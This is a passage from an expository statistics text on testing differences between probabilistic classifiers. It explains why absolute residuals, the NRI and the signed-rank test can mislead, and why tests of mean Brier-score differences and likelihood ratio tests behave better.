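The test was designed to compare two trained classifiers on cases that neither has used. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) found in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* that its false-positive rate was close to 5% in simulations under these conditions. The test accounts for how results vary with the choice of test cases, but not for how the classifiers vary with the choice of training data. When one model extends the other, researchers often test both on the training data, which violates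 the test's conditions.

DeLong's test also doesn't depend on the values of the probabilities, because only their order affects the AUC. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though every patient would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. The same change to B would keep its AUC at .97 but raise its Brier score from .09 to .49, and B would miss all four patients who developed diabetes.

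### Classifiers on which the tests disagree

Suppose three classifiers, C, D and E, each predict whether 200 patients will fall ill, and 100 of them do. At a threshold of .5, half of each classifier's errors are missed cases and half are false alarms. The table gives the probability each classifier assigned to what happened, so a value of .9 means a predicted probability of illness of .9 for a patient who fell ill, or .1 for one who stayed healthy.

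| Classifier | Correct decisions | Probability of the actual outcome when correct | Errors | Probability of the actual outcome when wrong | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 180 | .9 | 20 | .1 | .09 | .90 |
| D | 180 | .6 | 20 | .4 | .18 | .90 |
| E | 160 | .9 | 40 | .45 | .07 | .96 |

C and D make the same decision for every patient and are wrong on the same 20. McNemar's test finds no difference because there are no discordant pairs, and DeLong's test finds none because C and D rank the patients identically. The squared residuals do differ. C's are smaller by .15 on 180 patients, D's are smaller by .45 on the 20 errors, and the signed-rank test gives a p-value far below .001. C's probabilities are more useful to a patient because the event happens nine times in ten when C gives a probability of 90%, while D gives the same people 60%.

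Two tests can both be significant in opposite directions, as with classifiers D and E. If D and E err on different patients, McNemar's test has 60 discordant pairs, split 40 to 20 in D's favour, and gives p = .01. But E has a much better Brier score, and the signed-rank test favours E with p far below .001, because E's 40 errors are all close to the decision threshold and D never makes a confident prediction.

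The result of McNemar's test depends heavily on the threshold here. Lowering the threshold from .5 to .45 cuts E's errors from 40 to 20 and leaves D's at 20, so the test no longer detects a difference.

### When an error-rate test is the right choice

The squared residual summarizes the losses from decisions at every threshold. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of c and a missed case a loss of 1 − c. A decision-maker who trusts the probabilities then does best with a threshold of c. A healthy patient with a predicted probability p is a false alarm at every threshold up to p, so the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is p²/2, half the squared residual. The same calculation for an ill patient gives (1 − p)²/2. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use this relationship to recommend the Brier score when people make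 independent decisions about each case and the threshold is uncertain. Accuracy at .5 covers only the point in that average where both errors have the same loss.

The Brier score averages over every threshold, including ones clinicians wouldn't use. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, describe clinical scenarios in which it favours the wrong test or model. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, so a model's behaviour at 80% should hardly matter. Flores and colleagues address this with a version of the Brier score that averages only over a plausible range of thresholds.

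An error-rate test is the right choice when a known threshold determines what happens to each person. Clinical guidelines sometimes set one, as Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023) note in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*. If a clinic will treat everyone with a predicted risk above 10% and nobody below, raising the prediction for a person with diabetes from 60% to 90% does not change its decision. McNemar's test should then use the 10% threshold, with separate results for missed cases and false alarms unless the two are equally harmful. McNemar's test is also the natural choice for classifiers that output only a class.

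Comparing rankings is more suitable when capacity is limited. A programme with fifty places will take the fifty people with the highest scores, whatever their probabilities. If the number of places is known in advance, the share of those fifty who have the disease is a more direct measure than the AUC, which also depends on the order of people who would never get a place.

Nasrin and colleagues describe .5 as the default threshold and don't link it to any treatment decision, so McNemar's test compares their classifiers at a rather arbitrary threshold. They could have run a signed-rank test on residuals, since they had 19,230 pairs of recalibrated probabilities and known outcomes. The Brier scores were .0251 for random forest and .0245 for XGBoost. With that many pairs, even a difference this small might have been statistically significant, but it would hardly be a reason to choose one classifier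 over the other.

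## Adding a biomarker to a risk model

Medical researchers often compare two models that differ by a single variable. The old model predicts a disease from established risk factors such as age and blood pressure. The new model adds a biomarker, a biological measurement such as the level of a protein in the blood. FRESA.CAD, a free package for the statistics language R, tests the two models' residuals to check whether the biomarker improves the predictions.

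RDocumentation's *improvedResiduals* describes the four tests that the package offers:

- The sign test compares the number of people whose absolute residual fell with the number whose absolute residual rose.
- The signed-rank test ranks the changes in absolute residuals by size. (The page calls it a "paired Wilcoxon rank-sum test", which mixes up Wilcoxon's two tests.)
- The paired t-test uses the average change in the absolute residual.
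- The F-test compares the variances of the two sets of residuals.

The p-values are one-sided, so only an improvement by the new model can be significant. The function also returns the net residual improvement (NeRI), the share of people whose residuals improved minus the share whose residuals got worse.

FRESA.CAD uses the same tests to build models. Its forward selection adds one variable at a time, provided the variable significantly improves the residuals. The page's example uses the signed-rank test to select predictors for patients with stage C prostate cancer, then tests whether age improves the resulting model. Any fault in the error measure therefore affects both the choice of variables and the final comparison.

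### What a change in the absolute residual measures

For a person who has the event (the disease or other outcome), the absolute residual is 1 − p. For a person who doesn't, it is p. The new model therefore reduces the absolute residual by:

with the event: (1 − p_old) − (1 − p_new) = p_new − p_old

without the event: p_old − p_new

Any rise in the prediction counts as an improvement for the first group, and any fall counts as an improvement for the second. The net reclassification index (NRI), which Pencina and colleagues introduced in 2008, has the same logic. Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, found about 800 papers that used the term and cited the original article. The category-free version counts every change in a prediction, however small:

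NRI = [P(up | event) − P(down | event)] + [P(down | no event) − P(up | no event)]

Each bracket ranges from −1 to 1, so the NRI ranges from −2 to 2 and is not a proportion of people, although researchers often describe it as one.

The sign test uses the same two brackets but weights them by the size of the two groups. If ρ is the share of people with the event, then:

NeRI = ρ × (event part) + (1 − ρ) × (no-event part)

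Kerr and colleagues call this the population-weighted NRI. For the eight patients from the earlier sections, with A as the old model and B as the new one, each part is .75 − .25 = .5, so the NRI is 1 and the NeRI is .5. The two weights are equal because half the patients developed diabetes.

When the event is rare, the weights are very unequal. Kerr and colleagues used data on 5,878 people, of whom 209 developed coronary heart disease during a median follow-up of 5.8 years. The new model added a coronary artery calcium score to the usual risk factors. The event part of the category-free NRI was .378 and the no-event part was .319, for a total of .70. The NeRI would be about .32, and the 209 people with heart disease would contribute only .013 of it.

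Weighting the NRI by population can change its sign. Kerr and colleagues also calculated an NRI that counts only moves across a five-year risk of 10%. Adding the calcium score moved a net 40 people with heart disease and a net 156 people without it into the high-risk group. The unweighted NRI is +.164 and the population-weighted NRI is −.020. Neither is enough to judge whether the score is useful. The score added about four false alarms for each extra true case, fewer than the nine that are acceptable at a 10% threshold. A doctor who accepts that threshold should therefore prefer the new model, even though it makes more errors.

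The paired t-test has a similar relationship with the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI), which Pencina and colleagues proposed in the same article. The discrimination slope of a model is its average prediction for people with the event minus its average prediction for people without it. The IDI is the new model's slope minus the old model's:

IDI = (average rise with the event) + (average fall without the event)

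The IDI is the average rise in predicted risk among events plus the average fall among non-events. The average reduction in the absolute residual weights the first term by the event rate ρ and the second by 1 − ρ. If each model's average prediction equals ρ, as it does for a logistic regression on its own training data, the average reduction is 2ρ(1 − ρ) times the IDI. The t-test on absolute residuals then tests the IDI on a different scale.

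One advantage of the signed-rank test over the category-free NRI is that it ranks the changes by size. In the heart disease data, the new prediction was within one percentage point of the old one for 53% of the people without the event. The NRI counts these small changes as much as large ones, whereas the signed-rank test gives them the smallest ranks.

### Why the absolute residual is not a proper score

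All three tests on absolute residuals have a more basic problem, which is that the absolute residual is not a proper score. Suppose a person's true risk is q and a model reports p. The expected absolute residual is:

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

If a patient's true risk is q and the model reports p, the expected absolute residual is a straight line in p. The line slopes upwards when q is below .5, so the best report is p = 0, and it slopes downwards when q is above .5, so the best report is p = 1. For a patient whose risk is 30%, a model therefore gets a smaller expected residual by reporting 0% than by reporting 30%.

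The expected squared residual is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p = q, so the squared residual is a strictly proper score.

Van Calster and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with an event rate of 30.4%. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people and compared the true risks with ten distorted versions. Six of the ten had a smaller mean absolute residual than the true risks. The table shows three of these six. (The log-odds of a risk p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

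| Predictions | Mean absolute residual | Discrimination slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | .354 | .163 | .177 |
| Log-odds lowered by 1 | .319 | .110 | .203 |
| Log-odds doubled | .302 | .216 | .190 |
| Risks below .5 divided by 10, and the others moved just as close to 1 | .282 | .231 | .232 |

The last of the four models has the best absolute residual and discrimination slope, but its Brier score is worse than that of a model that gives everyone the average risk.

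### One hundred people with the same risk

A small example shows how much the choice of residual can matter. Suppose 100 people each have a true risk of .3, and 30 of them have the event. Model H correctly gives everyone a probability of .3, and model Z gives everyone 0. The paired difference is H's error minus Z's, so a positive difference means Z did better.

| | 30 people with the event | 70 people without it | Average |
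|---|---|---|---|
| H's absolute residual | .7 | .3 | .42 |
| Z's absolute residual | 1 | 0 | .30 |
| **Paired difference** | −.3 | +.3 | +.12 |
| H's squared residual | .49 | .09 | .21 |
| Z's squared residual | 1 | 0 | .30 |
| **Paired difference** | −.51 | +.09 | −.09 |

In the signed-rank test on absolute residuals, all 100 differences have the same size, so each gets the average rank of 50.5. The 70 positive differences have a rank sum of 70 × 50.5 = 3,535. Under the null hypothesis, this sum has a mean of 2,525 and a standard deviation, allowing for the ties, of 252.5. So z = 1,010/252.5 = 4.0 and p = .00006, in favour of Z.

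**Signed-rank test on squared residuals.** The 70 small differences are tied, so each gets the average of ranks 1 to 70, which is 35.5. The 30 large ones each get 85.5, the average of ranks 71 to 100. The positive ranks sum to 70 × 35.5 = 2,485 and the negative ones to 30 × 85.5 = 2,565. The standard deviation of the rank sum is 277, so z is .14 in favour of H, and p = .89.

The average difference in squared residuals is .09 in favour of H. The standard deviation of the differences is .276, so the standard error is .0276. A paired t-test gives t = 3.3 and p = .0015.

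The same 100 outcomes therefore support Z, neither model, or H, depending on how we test them. Only the t-test on squared residuals gives the right answer, because it tests the difference between the two Brier scores. Ranking the squared residuals ignores that each of H's 30 wins is almost six times as large as each of its 70 losses.

The near-zero result of the second test is also partly luck. People without the event always have the smaller differences here, and in a large sample their ranks make up about (1 − ρ)² of the rank total, where ρ is the event rate. That share is one half when ρ is 29.3%. At lower event rates, even the test on squared residuals favours Z. If the true risk were .1, H predicted .1 and there were 10 events, z would be 6.0 in favour of the model that predicts zero risk for everyone.

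None of FRESA.CAD's four tests would favor H in the original example. The sign test and the signed-rank test on absolute residuals both give z = 4.0 in favor of Z, and the t-test on absolute residuals gives t = 4.3 in favor of Z. The F-test finds no difference, because H's residuals (.7 and −.3) have the same variance as Z's (1 and 0). Z's flaw is a constant error in its predictions, which the variance ignores.

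Rounding error can hide the problem. In floating-point arithmetic, .7 − 1 comes out very slightly larger in size than .3. Unless one rounds the differences before ranking them, the 30 people with the event therefore get the highest ranks, and z for the absolute residuals drops from 4.0 to .14.

### Markers with no predictive value

Z is an extreme model, but the same weakness affects realistic comparisons. Janes, Li and Pepe (2014), in *Net risk reclassification p values*, simulated studies from a population of 10,000 people with an event rate of 10.2%. They added four biomarkers with no predictive value. Each study used 420 people for training and another 420 or 840 for testing. A valid test at the 5% level should show an improvement in about 5% of the studies.

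| Method | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| NRI, training data | 63.0% |
| NRI, test data | 18.8% to 34.4% |
| Likelihood ratio test | about 5% |

The change in AUC rarely produced a false positive. Janes and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop reporting p-values for the NRI.

Their abstract gives these rates for "the NRI statistic" without specifying the version. A similar simulation by Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, reports two versions separately. They trained models on about 420 people from a simulated cohort of 10,000 and tested them on the other 9,581, repeating this 100 times. The four added markers were pure noise, yet the category-free NRI was significantly positive in 62% of the test sets and an NRI with a single threshold at 1% risk in 82%. The change in AUC was never significantly positive. A very large test set therefore doesn't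 protect either version of the NRI from false positives.

More test data can't help because the expected value of the NRI is above zero. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, showed that this can happen when a useless marker is added to a poorly fitting model. In the 2013 simulation, adding the useless markers raised the coefficient of the baseline risk score from 2.03 to 2.09, which suggests how this happens. The steeper slope raises the predictions of high-risk people more often than those of low-risk people. Since high-risk people have more events, the NRI counts the shift as an improvement even though the markers add no information.

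Doubling the log-odds, as in the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, is a clearer case. It raises every risk above .5 and lowers every risk below .5, so the category-free NRI equals 2 × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) at a threshold of .5. With their figures for the true model, that is 2 × .248, or about .50, even though the new model contains no new variable, ranks people exactly as before, and has a worse Brier score.

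The sign test can be misleading even when the NRI is not. Suppose a useless marker lowers the predictions of 60% of people and raises those of 40%, regardless of who has the event. This can happen when the marker has a few very high values, as many blood tests do, and its estimated coefficient happens to be positive. The event part of the NRI is then −.2 and the no-event part is +.2, so the NRI is correctly zero. But with an event rate of 10%, the share of people whose absolute residual improves is .1 × .4 + .9 × .6 = .58. Among 420 people this is 3.3 standard errors above one half, so the sign test would wrongly indicate a clear improvement.

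### Nested models and the test of the added coefficient

The likelihood ratio test behaves well in these simulations because it was designed for this kind of comparison. Two models are nested if the smaller one is a special case of the larger. With established risk factors X and a new marker Y, a logistic regression for the new model is:

log-odds of the event = β₀ + β₁X + β₂Y

Setting β₂ to zero gives the old model, so the natural null hypothesis is β₂ = 0. The likelihood ratio test compares the probability of the observed outcomes under the two fitted models. If the null hypothesis is true, twice the difference in their log-likelihoods approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each added coefficient. The test thus allows for the fact that an extra variable always improves the fit to the training data a little. The Wald test, which divides the estimate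 of β₂ by its standard error, is closely related.

Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, proved that a separate test of performance is redundant. For the true risks given X and given X and Y, ten null hypotheses are equivalent, including equal risks for everyone, equal AUCs, an IDI of zero and a category-free NRI of zero. The argument for the IDI is short. A model that reports true risks has a discrimination slope equal to the variance of those risks divided by ρ(1 − ρ). The difference between the two variances is the average squared difference between the two risks, so:

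IDI = E[(risk given X and Y − risk given X)²] / ρ(1 − ρ)

The numerator of the IDI is an average of squared changes in risk, so the IDI is zero only if the biomarker Y changes nobody's risk. The numerator also equals the fall in the expected Brier score.

Although the null hypotheses are the same, the tests differ greatly in power. Pepe and colleagues simulated a baseline marker with an AUC of 0.7 and added a second marker that was either useless or moderately useful. The table shows their results for 100 people with the event and 900 without it.

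| Test at the 5% level | False-positive rate, useless marker | Power, useful marker |
|---|---|---|
| Wald test of β₂ | .051 | .908 |
| DeLong's test, ignoring the fitting of the models | .002 | .280 |
| Change in AUC, with the models refitted in each bootstrap sample | .014 | .666 |

DeLong's test almost never gives a false positive here and misses most real improvements, because it doesn't account for model fitting. If the marker is useless, its estimated coefficient is close to zero and the two models make nearly the same predictions. The difference in AUC then doesn't follow the normal distribution that the test assumes. The same tests were not conservative when Pepe and colleagues compared X with an unrelated marker of equal accuracy, which suggests that nesting is the cause.

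In data from 284 patients, adding serum creatinine, a measure of kidney function, to a risk model for narrowing of the kidney's artery raised the AUC from .78 to .82. The Wald test gave p < .001 and DeLong's test gave p = .014. Pepe and colleagues then added random noise to the creatinine values to make a weaker marker. The Wald test was still significant (p = .009), but DeLong's test was not (p = .12).

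The test of the coefficient requires the regression to have roughly the right form, at least under the null hypothesis. If that is in doubt, Pepe and colleagues recommend fitting both models on training data and comparing their performance on separate test data. Many machine-learning models have no single coefficient to test. In both situations, a paired test on the test cases is still useful if it uses a proper score. A significant coefficient doesn't show that the marker is worth measuring, so Pepe and colleagues put more weight on estimating the size of the improvement than on testing for it.

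### How defenders of the NRI and IDI reply

The NRI and IDI are meant to supplement significance tests and the AUC, which Pencina, D'Agostino and Steyerberg call "useful but not sufficient" in *Extensions of net reclassification improvement calculations to measure usefulness of new biomarkers* (2011). Many markers that are strongly associated with the outcome barely change the AUC, and doctors care about whether a marker would change a patient's treatment. Pencina and colleagues also warn that NRIs from different studies are comparable only if the studies defined them in the same way.

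Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, gives a sympathetic but critical account of the replies to the later criticism:

- The IDI is asymptotically equivalent to a rescaled difference in Brier scores, so in that sense it is asymptotically proper.
- An NRI with one threshold, set at the event rate, is a proper measure of discrimination.
- The NRI and IDI measure discrimination, while the Brier score also reflects calibration. Researchers can recalibrate both models in the new population before they calculate either measure.

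The reply about recalibration works well for test data. If someone doubles the log-odds of a correct model, recalibration halves them again, and the false improvement disappears. The IDI's equivalence with the Brier score also requires calibrated models, so it doesn't hold in the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, where the doubled log-odds had a better discrimination slope but a worse Brier score.

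But recalibration can't explain the 63% false-positive rate in training data, because a logistic regression, the usual model in this work, is already calibrated to its own training data on average and in its slope. Kerr and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the standard formula for the NRI's variance, which ignores uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. They recommend bootstrap confidence intervals but note that researchers still need a method that works well for markers that add little.

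Cook points out a practical drawback of setting the threshold at the event rate. In the Women's Health Study, the average ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was about 3%, and a threshold at that level would label about 28% of the women as high risk, although the guideline threshold for statin treatment was 7.5%.

Cook advises starting with a likelihood ratio test for nested models, then assessing discrimination, calibration and reclassification, with separate results for people with and without the event. Cook describes the category-free NRI as a measure of association rather than of model improvement, and says it behaves erratically when the marker isn't normally distributed. A later review, *Net Reclassification Index Statistics Do Not Help Assess New Risk Models*, calls these statistics "unhelpful (at best) and misleading (at worst)".

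Researchers still use the category-free net reclassification improvement (NRI). *Unmasking residual cardiovascular risk*, a 2026 study of cholesterol measures, reports a "highly significant" category-free NRI after adding several markers to a model. Its models had roughly equal Brier scores, and the fullest model's was .094.

### Current guidance on performance measures

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) provides guidance that rates 32 measures on two criteria. A measure should be proper, and it should assess either statistical performance or the value of decisions, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures meet both criteria.

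The mean absolute residual, which the guidance calls the mean absolute prediction error, fails the first criterion, as does the discrimination slope. Van Calster and colleagues rate both as "inadvisable" because a wrong model can score better than the correct one, and they consider the NRI invalid for the same reason. Improper measures don't always mislead. When the group recalibrated ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model from the previous section, its mean absolute residual improved from .243 to .237, in line with its Brier score. But the absolute residual alone can't show whether a lower value reflects better predictions or more exaggerated ones.

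For a single model, the guidance recommends reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks in people with and without the event. The Brier score is optional in this case, since reporting discrimination and calibration separately is more informative. For comparing models on the same dataset, the guidance describes strictly proper measures such as the Brier score as more useful, although their values are hard to interpret on their own. FRESA.CAD's tests would fit this advice better if they used the average difference in squared residuals on new patients. The likelihood ratio test is a better criterion for choosing variables within a regression.

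## Search-engine evaluation and the symmetry assumption

Paired differences can be asymmetric even when the score is proper. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from information retrieval, the field that builds and evaluates search engines, where researchers have argued about significance tests for decades.

Researchers compare two search systems by running both on the same queries, called topics. Human assessors judge which documents are relevant to each topic, and each system gets a score for each topic. A common score is average precision, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the results. TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, provides shared test collections, usually with 50 topics each. The paired difference D is one system's score minus the other's on the same topic. Researchers usually want to know whether the mean of D would be zero over all the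 topics people might search for.

About 65% of papers at the field's main conferences use the paired t-test and about 25% use the signed-rank test, according to surveys that Urbano cites. Urbano argues that the field should stop using the signed-rank test.

### How textbooks present the two tests

Urbano traces the popularity of the signed-rank test to statistics teaching. He reviewed 25 textbooks: 11 general ones, 6 on non-parametric methods, and 8 for fields such as biology and psychology. Eighteen of the books describe non-parametric methods as making no assumptions, at least about the shape or parameters of a distribution, and nine call them "distribution-free". Someone who relied on one of these books would have about a 50% chance of not learning that the signed-rank test assumes symmetry.

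The books also make the t-test look more fragile than it is. The scores can have any shape as long as the mean of the differences is roughly normal, which the central limit theorem ensures in large samples. But five of the books apply the normality assumption to the raw scores, and only two apply it to the mean. Only ten discuss what happens in large samples.

Search scores are never normal, if only because they lie between 0 and 1, so a researcher following a typical decision chart will choose the signed-rank test. But the most visible sign of non-normal data is often skew, the one departure from normality that invalidates this test.

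### False-positive rates when the means are equal

Urbano first simulated paired differences from a skewed distribution with a mean of exactly zero, drawing 100,000 samples for each number of topics. At the 5% level, the signed-rank test rejected the null hypothesis in 11.7% of samples with 50 topics, 62.9% with 500 and 100% with 5,000. The t-test rejected it in 5.6%, 5.2% and 5.0% of samples at those sizes.

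Urbano measured the skew in real comparisons using 1,209 runs from TREC, where a run is one system's results on all the topics of a collection. Pairing the runs within each collection gave 53,703 pairs of systems. The absolute skewness of their differences was about .5 for the median pair and above 1 for about a quarter of the pairs. Some of this is noise, since 50 values from a normal distribution typically have an absolute skewness of about a third. But the observed values were well above what symmetric distributions with equally heavy tails would produce.

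Urbano then simulated differences at six levels of skewness, again with a mean of zero. The second column shows roughly how many of the TREC pairs had less skew than each level.

| Skewness | TREC pairs with less skew | Signed-rank, n = 50 | Signed-rank, n = 500 | Signed-rank, n = 5,000 | t-test, n = 50 | t-test, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .25 | 25% | 5.2% | 7.7% | 32.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
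| .5 | 50% | 6.1% | 15.6% | 84.1% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 75% | 9.2% | 45.2% | 100% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 14.1% | 75.7% | 100% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 99% | 31.6% | 99.2% | 100% | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 49.3% | 100% | 100% | 9.8% | 5.8% |

With 50 topics and median skew, the signed-rank test's false-positive rate is only slightly off. The error becomes serious with more skew or more topics. With 5,000 cases, a common size for a classifier's test set, even the mildest skew in the table gives a false-positive rate of 32%.

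Other departures from normality do not cause this problem. Urbano varied how heavy the tails were and how coarse the scores were while keeping the differences symmetric. For samples of 50 or more, the false-positive rate stayed between 4.7% and 5.1% for the signed-rank test and between 4.5% and 5.1% for the t-test.

### Why a larger sample makes it worse

The rank sum W+ equals the number of positive Walsh averages, so W+ divided by n(n + 1)/2 estimates the probability that two randomly chosen differences have a positive sum:

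θ = P(D₁ + D₂ > 0)

The test compares this estimate with ½. If D is symmetric about zero, θ is ½. If D is skewed, θ is generally some other number, even when the mean of D is zero. The standard deviation of the estimate shrinks as n grows, but the gap between θ and ½ stays the same. For large n, the expected z-value is approximately:

z ≈ √(3n) × (θ − ½)

Suppose D is an exponential variable with mean 1, shifted down by 1 so that its mean is 0. Its skewness is 2, and θ is .406. The expected z is about −1.2 for 50 topics and −3.6 for 500, so the test rejects in about a fifth of samples of 50 and about 95% of samples of 500.

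The t-test doesn't have this problem because it uses the mean of the differences. If the true mean is zero, the average of t stays close to zero, and the distribution of t approaches the normal curve as n grows.

When the differences are asymmetric, the signed-rank test can reject even if the means are equal, and it can favour the system with the worse mean. This differs from the familiar complaint, made by Benavoli and colleagues, that no two classifiers are exactly equally accurate, so any test will reject the null hypothesis given enough data. A t-test that rejects for that reason has still detected a real difference in the means, however small.

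### Simulations that support the signed-rank test

Parapar, Losada and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2020). Using runs from five TREC collections, they fitted a statistical model to the scores each system gave to relevant and non-relevant documents on each topic. To simulate a true null hypothesis, they drew two sets of results from the same fitted model and compared their average precision. The signed-rank and permutation tests rejected the null hypothesis about 5% of the time, as they should, while the t-test, the sign test and the bootstrap rejected it less often.

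Parapar and colleagues then improved one of the two simulated systems by raising the scores of its relevant documents. The signed-rank test and the sign test detected the improvement most often, and they recommended both. Parapar, Losada and Barreiro (2021) ran a second simulation in *Testing the tests* and, based on its results, recommended the signed-rank test as the field's reference tool.

Urbano argues that the conflict arises because these null data are exchangeable. Two outputs of the same model differ only by chance, so it doesn't matter which is labeled X and which Y. The differences are therefore symmetric, and the test's assumption holds by construction.

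Two different systems with the same mean need not be exchangeable, even if their scores have identical distributions. Here are three systems on 600 topics:

| Topics | K's score | L's score | M's score | K − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | .2 | .1 | .3 | +.1 |
| 200 | .3 | .2 | .1 | +.1 |
| 200 | .1 | .3 | .2 | −.2 |

Each of the three systems scores .1 on 200 topics, .2 on another 200 and .3 on the remaining 200, so all three have a mean of .2. K beats L by .1 on 400 topics and loses by .2 on the other 200. The 400 smaller differences have an average rank of 200.5 and a rank sum of 80,200, while the 200 larger ones have an average rank of 500.5 and a rank sum of 100,100. The Wilcoxon test therefore favours L (z = 2.45, p = .014), although the mean difference is zero.

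Two systems with the same score distribution can still have skewed score differences. Urbano, Corsi and Hanjalic (2021), in *How do Metric Score Distributions affect the Type I Error Rate*, simulated two systems that shared a score distribution fitted to one TREC system, and varied only how the two systems' scores depended on each other. One form of dependence gave differences with a skewness of almost zero, and another gave a skewness of −2.66.

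That study was part of a longer debate. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, had simulated new topics for pairs of different systems with equal mean scores. Across about 250 million p-values, the t-test and the permutation test had false-positive rates at the nominal level. The signed-rank test's rate was too high and rose with the number of topics. In 2021 Parapar and colleagues objected that simulating scores from standard parametric distributions would favour a parametric test like the t-test.

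Urbano and colleagues replied the same year that the 2019 simulations had used flexible, non-parametric distributions as well as parametric ones, and that the t-test performed equally well with both. They also found that only one of the eleven families of dependence in those simulations allowed skewed differences. With that family, the signed-rank test had an estimated false-positive rate of 15.2% for average precision. The original simulations had therefore mostly favoured the signed-rank test.

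Real data have not settled the dispute. In *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) again simulated the null hypothesis by drawing several runs from one fitted model. They also used 35 real systems with 687 topics, but they counted 590 of the 595 pairs as truly different and did not treat the other five as equal, so they could use the real data only to measure power, the ability to detect true differences. They recommend the signed-rank test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. But as Urbano notes, a correction for multiple comparisons can't fix p-values that are already wrong.

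Urbano has the stronger case because researchers compare different systems, not two random outputs of the same one, and the differences between systems in the TREC data are often skewed. Parapar and colleagues are right that the signed-rank test can be more powerful than the t-test when differences are symmetric with heavy tails. In 2019, Urbano and colleagues were also surprised to find that it had slightly higher power on some measures.

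### When the test's own null hypothesis is the right one

One can also defend the signed-rank test by saying that it isn't a test of means, so rejecting when the means are equal is no error. That leaves open what the test does show. Li and Johnson (2014) point out that statisticians use the same name for two tests with the same statistic. One tests whether a distribution is symmetric, and the other tests the median of a distribution already known to be symmetric. *Sign-Rank Test*, a set of university lecture notes for ST551, describes the null hypothesis as a value for the population's "center" and puts a question mark where the parameter's name should be.

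The null hypothesis of symmetry is useful when two models should be interchangeable. If a team moves a classifier to new hardware and expects only random changes in its predictions, a significant result is a good reason to investigate, even if the average loss has not changed.

The pseudo-median is harder to justify as a target. It is positive when the sum of two randomly chosen differences is more likely to be positive than negative. That criterion would suit someone running exactly two searches, but someone running thousands will notice the total difference, which depends on the mean.

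The pseudo-median also can't rank systems consistently. In the table above, the signed-rank test favours L over K with p = .014. The same calculation favours M over L and K over M, each with p = .014, so the pairwise results form a cycle. A comparison of means correctly shows no difference.

The pseudo-median is useful when the differences are close to symmetric but include a few extreme values that may be measurement errors. It then nearly equals the mean, and its sample estimate is less sensitive to those values than the sample mean is. If the differences are clearly skewed, even testing a hypothesis about the pseudo-median requires the corrected test by Ammous and colleagues.

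For classifiers, the usual claim is that one model has a lower Brier score or average loss. These are means, so the test should be about the mean.

### Why loss differences between classifiers are skewed

By the earlier formula for squared residuals, if A's probability is higher than B's, B does better by (pA − pB) × s when the patient stays healthy, where s = pA + pB, and A does better by (pA − pB) × (2 − s) when the patient falls ill. The second difference is (2 − s)/s times as large as the first, or 5.7 times for predictions of .2 and .1 and 99 times for .015 and .005.

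If A's probability exceeds B's by the same amount for everyone and the event rate is ρ, the paired difference has only two possible values. Its absolute skewness is:

(1 − 2ρ)/√(ρ(1 − ρ)), for ρ below ½

That is 0 when half the patients have the event, 2.0 at an event rate of 15%, 4.1 at 5% and 9.8 at 1%.

In the earlier example with a true risk of 15%, A predicts .2 for everyone and B predicts .1, so their expected Brier scores are equal. With 100 patients, the signed-rank test favours B whenever 22 or fewer fall ill, which happens 98% of the time, while the t-test's false-positive rate is 6.7%. The signed-rank test does much worse here than in Urbano's simulations with similar skewness because B has the smaller error on every healthy patient.

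The predictions of two real models rarely differ by a constant. If A's probability is higher than B's for some patients and lower for others, each outcome group contains differences in both directions, which makes the overall distribution more symmetric. The skew is greatest when one model predicts systematically higher risks, for example because its training data contained more events. A histogram of the paired differences, or a comparison of their mean and median, will usually show the skew.

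Switching to a t-test isn't always enough when events are rare. Suppose the true risk is 1%, A predicts 1.5%, B predicts 0.5%, and there are 500 patients. The expected Brier scores are again equal, but the sample will contain only about five events. The t-test rejects the null hypothesis about 13% of the time, mostly because B looks better in samples with two or fewer events. The number of events therefore matters more than the number of patients.

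### Three tests of the mean difference

The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. It assumes that the pairs are independent and that the mean of the differences is approximately normal. It is simple and works well for moderately skewed data once there are about 50 pairs, but strongly skewed data need several hundred.

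The null hypothesis of the sign-flip permutation test is that the two models are exchangeable on every case, so each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. The test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the mean difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For the eight patients from the first section, 58 of the 256 possible sign patterns give a mean at least that far from zero, so p = .23, close to the t-test's .22 and the signed-rank test's .25.

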